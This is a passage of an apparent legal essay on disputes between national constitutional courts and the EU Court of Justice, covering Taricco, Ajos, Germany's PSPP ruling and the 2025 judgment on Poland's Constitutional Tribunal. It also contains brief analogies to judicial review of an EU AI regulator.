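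To reach this result, the Court accepted that Italy had been free to treat limitation periods as substantive criminal law, since the EU had not harmonised them when the alleged frauds took place. It said that nobody had drawn its attention to these points in the first case. The judge in Cuneo had indeed not raised them, but the Court played down how much its position had changed. In 2015 it had found no retroactivity problem, and now it found one that protected every past defendant.

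The European court still held, however, that Article 325 required judges to set aside limitation rules that prevented serious fraud from being punished, unless doing so would breach the legality principle. Italy's parliament still had to repair the law, and could immediately apply longer limitation periods to offences that were not yet time-barred. National standards of rights protection remained acceptable only if they did not compromise the primacy, unity and effectiveness of EU law.

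The Court also declined to answer the third question, about supreme constitutional principles. It said an answer was unnecessary because it had already found its exception in the EU's own Charter and in the constitutional traditions that the member states share. According to Maes (2024), in *The notion of constitutional identity and its role in European integration*, agreeing with Italy could have given every national court a ground for refusing EU law, while rejecting Italy's position outright would have been hard to reconcile with the Union's treaty obligation to respect national identities.

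### Judgment 115/2018

The Italian court heard the case again on 10 April 2018 and published its judgment on 31 May. According to the English text on the website of the law firm Canestrini Lex, the court needed little reasoning because both prosecutions concerned acts before September 2015 and so had expired under the Court of Justice's answer.

The court went further and ruled that Italian judges could not apply the Taricco rule to any offence, whenever committed, because the "significant number" test was irreparably vague. It also found Article 325 itself too vague, since no citizen could foresee from reading it how it would affect a limitation period. Later case law could not fix this, because in Italy criminal liability has to be clear from a written text. In 1973 the court had relaxed the requirement of an act of parliament to admit Community law, but it now used that requirement as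 a reason to exclude the Taricco rule.

The Court of Justice had left the check on precision to "the national court". The Constitutional Court held that only it could carry out this check, and refused the Italian government's request to send the files back to the judges who had raised the question.

The outcome still respected EU law in form. The Italian court dismissed the constitutional challenge as unfounded, reasoning that EU law, as the Court of Justice now interpreted it, did not require what the Italian constitution forbade. It never declared any part of the treaty ratification invalid.

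Critics read the judgment as a disguised refusal. Piccirilli argues that the court applied its counter-limits in practice without formally invoking them. Gallo (2018), in *La Corte costituzionale chiude la "saga Taricco"*, sees an implicit denial that Article 325 has direct effect, that is, that national judges can apply it without further legislation. Donini (2018) adds that the court demanded more foreseeability than its earlier case law had, and doubts that ordinary criminal statutes could meet the standard. On Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, *Two Courts, two Languages* (2018) accepts that the dispute is over but calls the Italian court's manner "by no means conciliatory".

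Cartabia and Lattanzi (2020), in *Dialogue between Courts and the Taricco Case*, call the outcome highly satisfactory. Both had presided over the Italian court, and Lattanzi was the reporting judge for both of its decisions. As a test of good faith, they propose that a court whose position has not changed at all by the end of a dialogue probably wasn't listening. The Italian court does less well on that test than they suggest. It dropped some of its language and its most drastic remedy but kept its position on the substance, while the Court of Justice changed its position more.

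### Why the exchange worked

The Italian objection was narrow enough for the Court of Justice to answer, whereas a general complaint about lost sovereignty would have given it nothing to correct. Cartabia and Lattanzi stress the value of explaining national law to outsiders, and much of the order explains what a limitation period is in Italy and why it matters. In *Constitutional Pluralism Is Not Dead*, Bobić argues that constitutional courts should state their own view when they refer important cases, and notes that the Court of Justice welcomes this in its guidance to national courts. She makes the point about the German court's first reference, which critics attacked for announcing that court's view.

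The two legal orders also shared the principle at stake. The EU Charter, the European Convention on Human Rights and the Italian constitution all require criminal law to be precise and not retroactive. The Court of Justice could therefore make an exception to its own ruling without putting Italian law above EU law.

It also helped that the Italian judges asked the Court of Justice before refusing to follow its earlier ruling, because the Court could then change course without appearing to reward disobedience. The answer took just over ten months, which is fast for such a case.

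Finally, the Court of Justice could retreat without giving up much. Sparing past defendants meant the EU lost some tax and some convictions, but the duty to punish fraud still applied in future. Italy's longer limitation periods and a 2017 directive that partly harmonised the rules were also making the problem smaller.

### Ajos: asking and then refusing

A Danish dispute from the same years shows that a reference alone is not enough to settle a conflict. Ajos, a private company, dismissed Karsten Eigil Rasmussen in 2009, when he was 60 and had worked there since 1984. Danish law gave long-serving employees severance pay but denied it to those who could draw a pension from a scheme their employer had paid into. The Court of Justice ruled in 2010, in a case against a public employer, that this exclusion breached an EU directive against age discrimination. Directives do not directly bind private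 employers, so the claim against Ajos rested on an unwritten general principle of EU law that also prohibits age discrimination.

The Danish Supreme Court asked whether that principle overrode the statute in a dispute between private parties, and whether Danish judges could weigh the principle against legal certainty and the employer's legitimate expectations. On 19 April 2016 the Court of Justice answered that Danish judges had to read the statute in line with EU law or else set it aside, and that the employer's expectations could not change this.

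On 6 December 2016 the Danish court ruled for Ajos, by eight votes to one. The majority held that the statute's wording was too clear to reinterpret, and that Denmark's Accession Act, the law by which it had joined the Community, did not allow an unwritten principle of this kind to override a statute in a private dispute. They concluded that setting the statute aside would exceed their powers as judges.

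Danish courts, like Italian ones, had referred the issue to the Court of Justice twice, and legal certainty is a principle of EU law as well as of Italian and Danish law. One difference is that the Danish judges' questions did not mention the Accession Act, so the Court of Justice never had a chance to respond to the argument that decided the Danish case. The Italian Constitutional Court had set out its whole objection in its order for reference.

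A compromise was also easier in *Taricco* than in *Ajos*, because a court can more easily give up the state's power to punish than another person's right. In *Taricco*, leniency towards past conduct came at the expense of public funds. In *Ajos*, a compromise would have taken severance pay from Rasmussen's estate, which was claiming a right under EU law.

Disputes over frontier AI could fall on either side of that line. If a national court objected that an EU safety duty was too vague to justify a penalty, the Court of Justice could spare developers penalties for past conduct and keep the duty for the future, much as it did for the Italian defendants. If the national court objected to the duty itself, giving way would leave other people exposed to the model, and the Court would have the same reason to refuse as it had in *Ajos*.

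## Weiss: the German court rejects a European ruling

On 5 May 2020 the German Constitutional Court refused to follow a ruling by the European Court of Justice on a bond-buying programme worth more than two trillion euros. Danish judges had already rejected a European ruling in *Ajos*, a case about one man's severance pay. The German court had claimed this power since 1993 but had never openly used it against the Court of Justice. The German court and the Court of Justice disagreed about how closely judges should examine the work of an expert body, in this case the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets monetary policy for the countries that use the euro.

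### The tests Germany had built

The *Solange* rulings dealt with fundamental rights. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later added two other checks on EU law, one on the limits of the EU's powers and one protecting the core of the German constitution. Its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020) restates both before applying them.

The check on powers goes back to the Maastricht ruling of 12 October 1993. The Basic Law gives citizens the right to elect the Bundestag, Germany's parliament. The court reasoned that this right would mean little if the Union could enlarge its own powers without the Bundestag's consent. German authorities must therefore not apply EU acts that go beyond what the Bundestag has approved. Because the argument rests on the right to vote, voters can bring complaints against such acts. In the same ruling, the court described its dealings with the Court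 of Justice as a "cooperative relationship". *The judicial dialogue in the EU between law and politics* (Sandhu, 2024) recounts that critics later dismissed this phrase as a euphemism.

In its Lisbon ruling of 30 June 2009, the court set out identity review. The Basic Law's "eternity clause" bars even constitutional amendments from touching human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, the rule of law, the social state and federalism. The court held that the Bundestag cannot hand over to the Union what it could not abolish itself. The protected core includes parliament's control of the budget, so a European scheme that could leave German taxpayers with large, unpredictable losses might violate it.

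In *Honeywell* (2010), where an employer wanted it to disown a European ruling on age discrimination, the German court limited its own check on the Union's powers. It would declare an EU act ultra vires only if:

- it had first made a preliminary reference, so that the Court of Justice could interpret the treaties and rule on the act;
- the excess of power was manifest;
- the excess had a structural effect, meaning a significant shift of powers from the member states to the Union.

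An excess of powers usually meets the last condition if the Union would have needed a treaty change to act lawfully. The Court of Justice also has a margin of error, so the German court must accept its rulings even when there are weighty arguments against them, unless the reasoning is objectively arbitrary. The employer lost its case under this test.

The Czech Constitutional Court had already declared a Court of Justice ruling ultra vires in *Landtová*, decided on 31 January 2012. The case was about a supplement for Czech citizens whose pensions Slovakia had to pay after Czechoslovakia split. *Primacy's Twilight* (Petersen and Chatziathanasiou, 2021), a study for the European Parliament, argues that the decision most probably arose from a dispute between the Czech Constitutional Court and the country's Supreme Administrative Court, and that it has limited value as a precedent.

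### Gauweiler: the complaint takes shape

The German court's 2014 reference concerned the ECB's 2012 promise to buy the bonds of euro countries in difficulty. In *Gauweiler* (2015) the Court of Justice approved the plan. It required such purchases to be proportionate to the aims of monetary policy and to include safeguards against disguised lending to governments, which the treaties forbid. For example, the ECB should not announce its purchases in advance, and it should wait some time after a government issues a bond before buying it from investors.

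When the German court accepted this answer in June 2016, it also recorded its objections. The Court of Justice had taken the bank's stated aims as fact, allowed it wide discretion and reviewed its actions only lightly. The German judges thought this combination let EU bodies decide for themselves how far their powers reached. They repeated the criticism in their next reference, in July 2017, so the Court of Justice knew of it before ruling in *Weiss*.

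### Two trillion euros of bonds

That second reference concerned the Public Sector Purchase Programme, which began in March 2015. Inflation in the euro area was far below the ECB's target of just under 2%, and the bank wanted to raise it. The ECB and the national central banks bought government bonds from investors, which put money into the markets and pushed interest rates down. This was meant to lead households and firms to borrow and spend more.

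By 8 November 2019 the central banks had bought €2,088.1 billion of bonds under this programme, about four-fifths of their purchases under the ECB's wider scheme. National central banks made 90% of the purchases. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had the largest share, at 26.4%.

The treaties give the Union monetary policy for the euro countries but leave economic policy mostly to the member states. More than 1,700 people complained to the German court that the ECB had strayed into economic policy. In its questions to the court in Luxembourg, the German court set out the argument that the programme seemed to have an economic aim at least as important as its monetary one, because purchases on this scale made it much cheaper for governments to borrow and improved the position of commercial banks. The complainants also said the programme broke the ban on financing governments.

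The complainants argued that their own government and parliament had failed to do anything about the ECB's programme. They could not challenge the ECB directly, because the German court reviews only German public acts.

### What the Court of Justice checked

In *Weiss*, decided on 11 December 2018, the Court of Justice upheld the programme. It classified the measure by its aim, price stability, and by its means, which the ECB's statute allows. Side effects on government borrowing and on banks did not change the classification, even if the ECB had foreseen and accepted them. The Court had good reason for this, because a central bank influences prices by changing interest rates and the supply of credit. Every measure it takes therefore has economic effects, and it could not do its job if it had to avoid all the foreseeable ones.

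The Court then tested proportionality in three steps. It first asked whether bond purchases could raise inflation, and found no "manifest error" in the ECB's view that they could, since other central banks had used them and various studies supported them. It then asked whether a milder measure would have worked, and saw no sign that the ECB was wrong to say that a smaller or shorter programme would have been less effective. Because the subject was so complex, the Court required the bank only to use its expertise and the technical means available to it.

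The last step was to weigh the programme's benefits against its disadvantages. The Court looked only at the risk that central banks would lose money on the bonds, and found that the ECB had limited it sufficiently. It did not discuss savers, house prices or the other effects the complainants had in mind.

### What the German court wanted to see

The German judges heard ten experts at a two-day hearing in July 2019. All ten came from German institutions, and five worked for banks or for the banking and insurance associations. The ECB had answered written questions but chose not to attend. This left the judges with a rather one-sided panel, since low interest rates hurt German savers and insurers in particular.

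The court ruled the following May, by seven votes to one. It accepted that bond purchases could in principle raise inflation, and it allowed the ECB some latitude in weighing the consequences, but it wanted evidence that the bank had weighed them. The programme might weaken governments' incentive to repair their budgets and might inflate property prices. It reduced the returns on savings and private pensions, kept unviable companies alive on cheap credit, and moved risky bonds from commercial banks to central banks. It could also become so large that the ECB could not end it without endangering the euro. The court found no trace of such a weighing in the ECB's decisions, press releases or officials' public statements. In its summary, the Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), it said that judges could not effectively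 review the bank's use of its powers without documents showing that the weighing had taken place.

The German court therefore criticised the Court of Justice for using a proportionality test that left out most of the disadvantages and so had nothing to balance. The German judges also pointed out that the Court of Justice looks at real effects in almost every other field. If a member state restricts imports, for example, the Court asks for statistics or other evidence that the restriction works and that no milder measure would be enough. The German judges saw no reason to treat the ECB more gently, and called the *Weiss* ruling on this point "simply not comprehensible". Sandhu regrets that translation, because the judges had understood the ruling and meant that its reasoning was unacceptable as legal method.

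On this ground the court declared both the *Weiss* ruling and the ECB's decisions ultra vires. It ordered the Bundesbank to leave the programme within three months unless the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision showing that the side effects were not out of proportion to the aim.

The judges did accept the Court of Justice's conclusion that the programme did not finance governments, mainly because the central banks bought no more than a third of any bond issue and divided their purchases by a fixed formula. But they had serious doubts about how the Court had applied the *Gauweiler* safeguards. The ECB had offered to supply more information about the waiting period before purchases, and the Court had not asked for it. The judges also found no threat to constitutional identity.

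The court had formally met *Honeywell*'s first condition by making a reference in 2017, but it did not make another after *Weiss*. The Italian court in *Taricco* had used a reference to reopen a European ruling it could not accept. The German judges could have tried the same, with a much narrower question about which side effects the ECB had to consider. The Court of Justice would have had to answer that question, though it might have given the same answer as before.

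### Eight documents and a vote

The Court of Justice responded within three days by restating that only it can find that an EU institution has broken EU law, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*. This put the ECB in an awkward position, because it answers to the EU's institutions and a direct reply to the German court would have suggested that it also answered to the German judges.

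The Bundesbank provided a way round this by asking the Governing Council to share its reasoning. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021) sets out what happened next. At its regular meeting on 3 and 4 June 2020, the Council discussed the programme's costs and benefits and decided to continue it. The published account of the meeting mentions proportionality, although the two relevant decisions do not. On 24 June the Council agreed to release confidential papers, and two days later the German finance ministry sent eight documents to the Bundestag. From that weekend, members could read them in the parliament's secret records office, and several became public on 29 June.

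The ministry had already concluded that the ECB had met the court's requirements. On 2 July the Bundestag agreed by a large majority, with the far-right AfD voting against and the Left party abstaining. A few members of the governing Christian Democrats and the liberal FDP complained that the papers were in English, partly secret and inadequate. Members had had about five days to read them. The Bundesbank stayed in the programme.

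Some of the complainants went back to the court. One group wanted to see the secret papers, and another complainant wanted the Bundesbank to stop buying. In *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court explained why it had turned them down. An enforcement order can only give effect to the original judgment, but the complainants were asking the judges to assess later events. The government and parliament also had wide discretion over how to comply, and would have exceeded it only by doing nothing or something plainly inadequate. The court declined to say whether the ECB's weighing was good enough in every respect.

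The German court barely examined the weighing it received, although a year earlier it had considered the lack of one serious enough to override the Court of Justice. This made it possible to settle the conflict, but it also suggests that the court wanted its authority acknowledged at least as much as it wanted an analysis of economic effects such as house prices.

### The Commission's case against Germany

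On 9 June 2021, thirteen months after the ruling, the Commission opened an infringement procedure. DW's *EU launches infringement proceedings against Germany* reported that the Commission's letter described the judgment as a "serious precedent" for the German court and for the highest courts of other member states. According to Rocha's guide to the procedure, the Commission also objected that the German court had declared a European judgment ultra vires without referring the matter back to the EU court in Luxembourg. A commentary from the DCU Brexit Institute (2021) described the delay as hard to understand and noted that the Commission had announced the procedure around page 14 of a 25-page list of routine cases.

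In its August reply, Germany affirmed the primacy of EU law, recognised the authority of the Court of Justice, and promised to use all the means at its disposal to prevent another ultra vires finding. Agence Europe's *Karlsruhe Court ruling on ECB ‘quantitative easing’* reported that the Commission called these commitments "very strong" and closed the case on 2 December 2021, so it never reached the Court of Justice.

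Sandhu considers the promise to prevent a repetition empty. The German government cannot tell the Constitutional Court how to rule, because the Basic Law and the EU's own commitment to the rule of law both guarantee judges' independence. An infringement procedure against a court's judgment always has this weakness, because it is addressed to a government that did not write the judgment and cannot withdraw it. Giegerich (2021), in *All's well that ends well*, thought the ruling completely unnecessary but called the outcome "the best possible damage limitation". That seems fair, because the alternative was to ask the Court of Justice to condemn Germany for disobeying it, and the German judges might have refused to follow that ruling too.

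*The Dilemma of the Presumptuous Watchdog* (Graser, 2023) finds that the German court appears to have since returned to its earlier restraint. The court still claims the power of review, as it did after *Solange II*.

### Was the ruling justified?

The strongest argument for the German ruling concerns who controls an expert body. The Union has only the powers its member states have given it. If the ECB can name its own aim, choose its means with wide discretion and face review only for obvious mistakes, nobody outside the bank really decides where its powers end. The German court added that the bank's independence makes this worse. Voters cannot remove central bankers, and they accepted that arrangement only for monetary policy, so judges should strictly enforce its limits.

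Haltern (2021), in *Revolutions, real contradictions, and the method of resolving them*, adds a historical defence of the German court's ruling. He argues that national courts had never accepted the primacy of EU law unconditionally, so the ruling was not the sudden break it is commonly taken to be. In a 2015 case about a European arrest warrant, the German court applied its own standard of human dignity, contrary to the Court of Justice's position in *Melloni*. It then said that EU law, correctly understood, required the same result, and so saw no need to refer the question to the Court of Justice. Haltern considers that decision just as defiant as the later ruling, only more polite. He concedes, however, that the Court of Justice's judgment in *Weiss* was "not nearly as terrible" as the German court made out, and that the German ruling undermined the reference procedure on which uniform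 EU law depends.

The most damaging criticism comes from Petersen and Chatziathanasiou, who argue that the ruling fails the German court's own *Honeywell* test. The excess of power was not manifest, because the Court of Justice had reviewed the ECB much as it had always reviewed EU institutions, and most legal scholars accepted that approach. Nor was it structural. The German court gave the ECB three months to supply better reasons, but better reasons would not undo a real transfer of power from the member states to the Union.

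This last point is very hard to answer. The German judges replied that without reasons nobody could tell whether the bank had stayed within its powers. That is a reason to send the decision back, but it falls well short of proving that the bank had exceeded its powers. On the narrower question of whether the Court of Justice had done a proper balancing, the German court had the stronger argument.

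Other critics worried most about who would copy the ruling, and Poland's Constitutional Tribunal soon justified that worry. Some blamed constitutional pluralism for making such defiance respectable. *Constitutional Pluralism and Authoritarianism* (2020) argues that pluralism rests on human dignity and on checks against concentrated power, so a government that dismantles those checks at home cannot credibly invoke pluralism abroad. This works as a defence of the theory, but a politically controlled court can still cite the German ruling even if its appeal to pluralism isn't credible.

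### Judges and an expert AI regulator

The AI Office will have to make judgments much like the ECB's. Suppose it orders a developer to withhold a frontier model because the Office's evaluators believe the model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The order may deprive hospitals and laboratories of a useful tool, favour the developer's competitors, and upset a government whose armed forces had planned to use the model. A court following *Weiss* would ask whether the evaluators had made an obvious mistake, while one following the German ruling would also ask for a document showing that the Office had considered these other effects.

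How far judges should defer depends on which part of the decision they are examining. They can check whether the evaluators addressed contrary results when assessing the danger, but should leave the conclusion to the evaluators. They can reasonably require the regulator to identify and weigh side effects, while letting it decide how much weight each deserves. Judges should decide for themselves whether the Office has the legal power to act at all, and a regulator's description of its own aim should not settle that question.

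The German court treated the last two questions as one. It treated the ECB's failure to explain its decision as a lack of power to make it, which turned a fault that the ECB could repair in weeks into a constitutional conflict. A court reviewing an AI regulator could avoid this by sending a poorly explained decision back with a deadline, and leaving it in force in the meantime if the danger it addresses is serious.

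The treaties guarantee the ECB's independence, which gave the Court of Justice a reason to defer to the bank. The German court saw the same independence as a reason for stricter review. Both arguments apply less strongly to the AI Office because it belongs to the Commission, which answers to the European Parliament. Any case for deferring to the Office would have to rest on the quality of its technical work.

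The ECB already had a duty to give reasons, but it was too general to prevent the clash. EU law requires institutions to state reasons for their acts, and in *Weiss* the Court of Justice called this duty fundamentally important where a body has broad discretion. Yet the Court did not read it as requiring an account of the programme's wider economic effects. A more specific duty would probably have helped. The German finance ministry said that the Governing Council had assessed the programme regularly from the beginning, and Petersen and Chatziathanasiou think the bank needed only to describe slightly differently what it presumably considered anyway. If the ECB had published an account of those effects in 2015, the German court would have lost its main ground for calling the programme ultra vires, though it might have looked for another because it had disliked the Court of Justice's light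 review since *Gauweiler*.

A duty to give reasons for AI decisions would therefore have to specify what the reasons must cover, such as the tests the evaluators ran, the milder measures they considered and the people who would lose from the decision. The German court also held that the ECB's duty to weigh side effects grew stricter as the programme became larger and lasted longer. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator could stop a dangerous release on the first day with a page of reasons, but would have to give a full account if the restriction was still in force months later.

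Secrecy is a harder problem, because a complete report on how a model helps with pathogens would be dangerous. The bond cases offer two partial solutions. The German judges accepted that the ECB had to keep its waiting period secret until it had bought the bonds, but saw no reason to hide it afterwards. Members of the Bundestag also read the bank's confidential papers in a secure room. Judges and a few cleared parliamentarians could read an AI evaluation in the same way, though some findings about pathogens would stay dangerous for much longer than a central bank's trading plans stay sensitive.

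## Poland: the Constitutional Tribunal against the Court of Justice

In 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution and told Polish judges not to apply them, which went further than the German Constitutional Court had gone over bond purchases. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that these rulings broke EU law and that the Tribunal was not an independent court. The second finding has no parallel in the German and Italian disputes. It is a problem for any theory of accommodation between courts, because conditional deference and judicial dialogue both require a genuine court on each side.

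### Three seats filled twice

The Sejm, the lower house of Poland's parliament, elects the Tribunal's 15 judges for nine-year terms. In October 2015, just before a general election, the outgoing majority, led by Civic Platform, elected five new judges. Three of the seats were due to fall vacant before the new parliament met, and the other two in December, after it had met. President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in any of the five. The Law and Justice party (PiS) won the election and elected five judges of its own in the new Sejm.

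On 3 December 2015 the Tribunal ruled that only the parliament sitting when a seat falls vacant may fill it. The October elections were therefore valid for three seats and invalid for two, and the President had to swear in the three validly elected judges. He swore in the PiS candidates instead. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-448/23* (2025), the three judges never took up their duties.

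The Tribunal's president at the time would not let the three PiS replacements hear cases. *La fine delle “Corti ribelli”?* (Silvestre, 2026) counts six statutes from 2015 and 2016 intended to restructure the Tribunal and raise the number of judges it needed for a decision. When the Tribunal struck down some of these changes in March 2016, the prime minister refused to publish the ruling, which kept it from taking legal effect.

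At the end of 2016 a new law let the President of Poland appoint an acting head of the Tribunal. The acting head, Julia Przyłębska, admitted the three replacements and let them take part in choosing the permanent head. The judges received notice of that meeting on the day it took place, and one of them was absent. Eight of the 14 present refused to vote and asked to postpone the meeting until the fifteenth could attend. The others put forward candidates without the majority the constitution requires, and Przyłębska got the post.

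Civic Platform and PiS both broke the appointment rule in 2015. Civic Platform's two surplus judges never sat, but PiS kept its three in defiance of the Tribunal's rulings.

### The rulings of 14 July and 7 October 2021

PiS also changed how Poland appoints and disciplines its other judges. It reshaped the National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes candidates for judgeships, and set up a Disciplinary Chamber in the Supreme Court. In April 2020 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the Chamber's disciplinary cases against judges. This was an interim measure, a temporary order that protects the rights at stake until the Court rules.

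The Disciplinary Chamber asked the Tribunal whether such orders were binding. On 14 July 2021 the Tribunal answered that the order suspending the Chamber was not, which allowed the Chamber to keep operating. It reasoned that the order was ultra vires, because Poland had never transferred authority over the organisation of its courts to the Union, and that it also violated Poland's constitutional identity. Polskie Radio reported that the EU later imposed daily fines on Poland.

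The second case began with a request from the prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki. In March 2021 the Court of Justice had objected to Polish reforms that stopped courts from reviewing appointments to the Supreme Court. It relied on Article 19(1) of the Treaty on European Union, which obliges member states to provide effective legal protection and so requires independent courts. On 7 October 2021 the Tribunal ruled on the treaty as the Court of Justice had interpreted it:

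- Articles 1 and 4(3), on "ever closer union" and loyal cooperation, went beyond the powers that Poland had transferred.
- Article 19(1) was unconstitutional where it allowed Polish judges to set aside the constitution or to review the appointment of other judges.
- Polish judges could not refuse to apply a Polish statute because the Court of Justice had found it contrary to EU law.

The European Commission replied the same day that EU law prevails over national law, "including constitutional provisions", and that it would use its powers to defend this principle (Los Angeles Times, *Court rules Poland’s Constitution has primacy over European Union laws*, 2021).

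Silvestre contrasts these rulings with the German one, which contested a single decision about the division of powers in a technical field. The Polish Tribunal instead attacked the independence of judges, one of the Union's basic values. In her view, western European courts invoke reserved core principles to give citizens more protection, whereas the Tribunal used them to shield the government from judges. The German conflict could also be resolved if the European Central Bank supplied better reasons, but the Polish Tribunal would have been satisfied only if the Court of Justice had abandoned its case law on judicial independence.

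The Tribunal made no preliminary reference in either case. Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* treats this as a sign of bad faith, because a reference was the obvious way to avoid a conflict. That seems right, although the Danish court in *Ajos* showed that a court can make a reference and still refuse to follow the answer.

### The judgment of 18 December 2025

The Commission opened an infringement procedure in December 2021 and took Poland to the Court of Justice in July 2023. Five months later Donald Tusk's pro-European coalition took office, and in January 2024 it conceded every complaint. The Court ruled anyway, because only it can establish that a state has breached the treaties, even when the state admits the breach. It had no chance to rule in the earlier case against Germany because the Commission closed it. Before the Polish ruling, Advocate General Dean Spielmann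 had called the Tribunal's position an "unprecedented revolt" in the Court's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-448/23* (2025).

The Court upheld the Commission's whole case. It first found that both rulings breached the right to effective judicial protection. The October ruling barred Polish judges from checking whether other judges had been lawfully appointed, and the July ruling denied that the interim measures were binding. The Court added that a member state may not change its legislation "or indeed its case-law" in a way that reduces protection of the rule of law. A constitutional court's judgments can therefore put its country in breach, just as a parliament's statutes can.

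The Court again relied on *Costa*'s reasoning on primacy. A national judge must set aside any national rule, even a constitutional one, that conflicts with an EU rule judges can apply directly. Article 19(1) is such a rule.

The Court rejected the Tribunal's appeal to Poland's constitutional identity for two reasons. First, Poland joined the Union freely, and the values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, including the rule of law, then became binding obligations that it could not later escape. Second, the national identity clause has the same rank as Articles 2 and 19, so it must be read together with them and cannot override them. The clause does not give states "the power to derogate unilaterally from the provisions of EU law".

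In the passage with the widest reach, the Court held that only the EU courts may decide the limits of the Union's powers, because this always involves interpreting EU law. If a national court doubts whether the Union has a power, whether an EU act exceeds it, or whether an act disregards national identity, it must ask the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling and may not settle the question itself. The same applies if it doubts an interpretation that the Court of Justice has already given.

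The judgment extends the rule in *Foto-Frost* from EU acts to the Court's own rulings. National judges who disagree with a ruling may ask the Court again, as Italy's judges did in *Taricco*. They may not reject the ruling themselves, as the German judges did in 2020, even if they made a reference first.

### Why the Tribunal was not a court

Finally, the Court considered the Tribunal's independence. EU law requires a "tribunal established by law", which covers both the statute that creates the court and how judges come to sit on it. An irregular appointment breaches this requirement if it violates a fundamental rule of the appointment procedure and gives people reasonable grounds to doubt the judges' neutrality. According to Silvestre, the Court also required proof of a lack of independence.

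The three appointments of December 2015 failed this test, as did Przyłębska's appointment as head of the Tribunal in 2016. Hers mattered more than an ordinary judge's because the head forms the panels and directs the Tribunal's work, so political influence over that post could affect every case.

The European Court of Human Rights had already condemned the 2015 appointments in *Xero Flor v Poland* on 7 May 2021. That ruling covered only the irregularly appointed judges, whereas the Court of Justice held that the Tribunal as a whole no longer met the standard.

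The judgment did not settle whether Polish judges must treat the Tribunal's rulings as void. Jakub Jaraczewski and Laurent Pech think an earlier judgment, from September 2025, suggests they must in disputes governed by EU law (*Kangaroo Courts and EU Law*, Verfassungsblog, 2026). It is also unclear whether the findings about Przyłębska extend to her successor, Bogdan Święczkowski.

Jaraczewski and Pech also criticise the order in which the Court addressed the issues. They argue that if the Tribunal was not a court, it could not issue judgments, so the long discussion of what constitutional courts may do was irrelevant. They suspect that this discussion, about two-thirds of the text, was meant for genuine constitutional courts, especially the German one.

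They are right about the logic. But if the Court of Justice had decided the Tribunal's status first, it could have stopped there and left open whether an honest constitutional court may review EU powers. By deciding the question of review first, it made a rule that also covers Germany's Constitutional Court, in a case whose facts made resistance look indefensible. That order was convenient for the Court of Justice, and it is a reason to be careful about how much the Polish case proves against better courts.

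### The Polish objection

A former PiS prime minister called the judgment a "usurpation" intended to deprive Poland of its sovereignty, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025). Brussels Signal's *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (2025) gives the legal version of this complaint, which is that the Court of Justice now decides how far its own authority extends, although no treaty gave it that power. On this view, an international body with that power is incompatible with democracy and the supremacy of the constitution.

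Part of this is correct, because primacy and the Court's monopoly on invalidating EU acts both rest on its own case law. After December 2025, nobody outside the EU courts can establish, as a matter of EU law, that the Court has exceeded its powers. The member states can overrule it only by amending the treaties, which requires all 27 to agree. The German judges had a similar worry about EU bodies that define their own powers, and the fact that a discredited tribunal shares this worry doesn't make it wrong.

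But the Tribunal's alternative has the same defect, because the Tribunal also claims to decide where its own authority ends, and it has used that claim more crudely. When Tusk's majority passed a bill to reform the Tribunal, President Duda sent it to the Tribunal, which found it unconstitutional. If every constitutional court had the power the Polish one claims, 27 bodies would each set the limits of EU law for their own territory, whereas the Court of Justice at least draws its judges from all the member states.

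The narrower claim, that the organisation of courts is a purely national matter, is even weaker. The Court of Justice accepts that states organise their own judiciaries but requires them to respect EU law when they do. Polish judges apply EU law every day, and courts in other member states have to rely on their decisions. If a government can pick the judges who hear cases against it, people there cannot enforce their EU rights.

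### Kelemen and Pech against pluralism

R. Daniel Kelemen and Laurent Pech had warned of a dispute like this in *The Uses and Abuses of Constitutional Pluralism* (2019). They argued that if national courts may sometimes refuse to follow EU law and no higher authority decides when, a government that has taken over its constitutional court can obtain a refusal whenever it needs one. The ruling will use the language of constitutional identity and cite respected courts, which can hardly object to a power they claim themselves. One of their examples was a 2016 ruling in which Hungary's Constitutional Court, by then full of government appointees, invoked constitutional identity in a dispute over relocating asylum seekers.

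Kelemen had argued that primacy leaves a state enough lawful choices. If an EU obligation conflicts with its constitution, the state can amend the constitution, negotiate a change to EU law or an exemption from it, or leave the Union.

Bobić defends a limited form of constitutional pluralism in *Constructive Versus Destructive Conflict* (2020). She argues that conflict between courts is normal and often improves the system, because each side corrects the other's mistakes. A conflict stays constructive as long as both sides accept the values in Article 2, such as democracy, equality, human rights and the rule of law. Courts may reasonably disagree about what these values require, but they may not dispute the values themselves. Bobić considers a conflict that attacks the values destructive, and she places Poland in that category.

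She denies that this turns pluralism into a hierarchy with EU law at the top. Article 2 describes its values as common to the member states, and national constitutions contained them before the Union did. Courts can also agree that certain conduct violates the rule of law without agreeing on exactly what the rule of law demands.

Her distinction works well for Poland. A government that seats judges in defiance of its constitutional court, and then has the reshaped court forbid other judges to examine appointments, violates the rule of law on any plausible reading. The distinction is less useful in closer cases, because someone has to decide which kind of conflict it is. If the Court of Justice decides, national courts can disagree with it only within limits it sets. If each national court decides for itself, a captured court will always find its own resistance constructive. Loughlin's dilemma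 about hierarchy therefore still applies, but only to disputed cases.

Kelemen and Pech prove less than they suppose. PiS needed no theory of European law to gain control of the Tribunal. It did so by refusing to publish a ruling, ignoring others and rewriting the law on the Tribunal. Pluralism later provided respectable language for the 2021 rulings, which may have won them some sympathy abroad, but a theory of absolute primacy would not have put the lawful judges back on the Tribunal. Diritti Comparati instead blames the Commission for waiting for a direct attack on primacy before challenging the Tribunal's independence in court.

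### The room that remains

Under EU law, the judgment means that a national court may never have the last word against the Court of Justice. *Solange* review, the German ultra vires test and the Italian counter-limits are lawful only until a court acts on them. Diritti Comparati concludes that pluralism cannot accommodate conflicts as serious as the Polish one, and that the identity clause can help courts to cooperate only if they first accept the Union's basic rules.

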